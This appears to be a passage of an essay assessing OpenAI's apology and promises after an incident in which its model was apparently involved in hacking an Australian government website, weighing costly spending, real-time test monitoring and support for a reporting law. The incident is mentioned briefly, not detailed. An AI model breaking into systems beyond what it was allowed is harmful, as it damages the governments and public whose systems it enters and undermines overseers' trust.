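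In a blog post on 29 September, reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026), OpenAI promised to fund better cyber defences and set up a local task force. It also said that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on searching its records for similar incidents, which would come to over US$180 million in a year. Much of that spending is not a cost of apologising. The search covers incidents around the world, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about them. A company that wanted to sell safe products would have to do something similar even if it didn't care what Australians thought of it. The money for Australia's defences is closer to a cost of apologising.

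Kwon's most useful evidence was about what OpenAI had done since. He said it now monitors models in real time during tests, which had let it tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. He was promising this kind of prompt disclosure, and the state government can say whether it happened. But it is only one case, from the week before the hearing, when any company would have been especially careful to behave well.

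He also said that OpenAI would support a law requiring companies to report such incidents. Saying so required no sacrifice, and the law would bind its competitors as well. But if parliament passes one with proper penalties, the next company to find its model inside a government website will have a reason to report it, regardless of how sorry it is.
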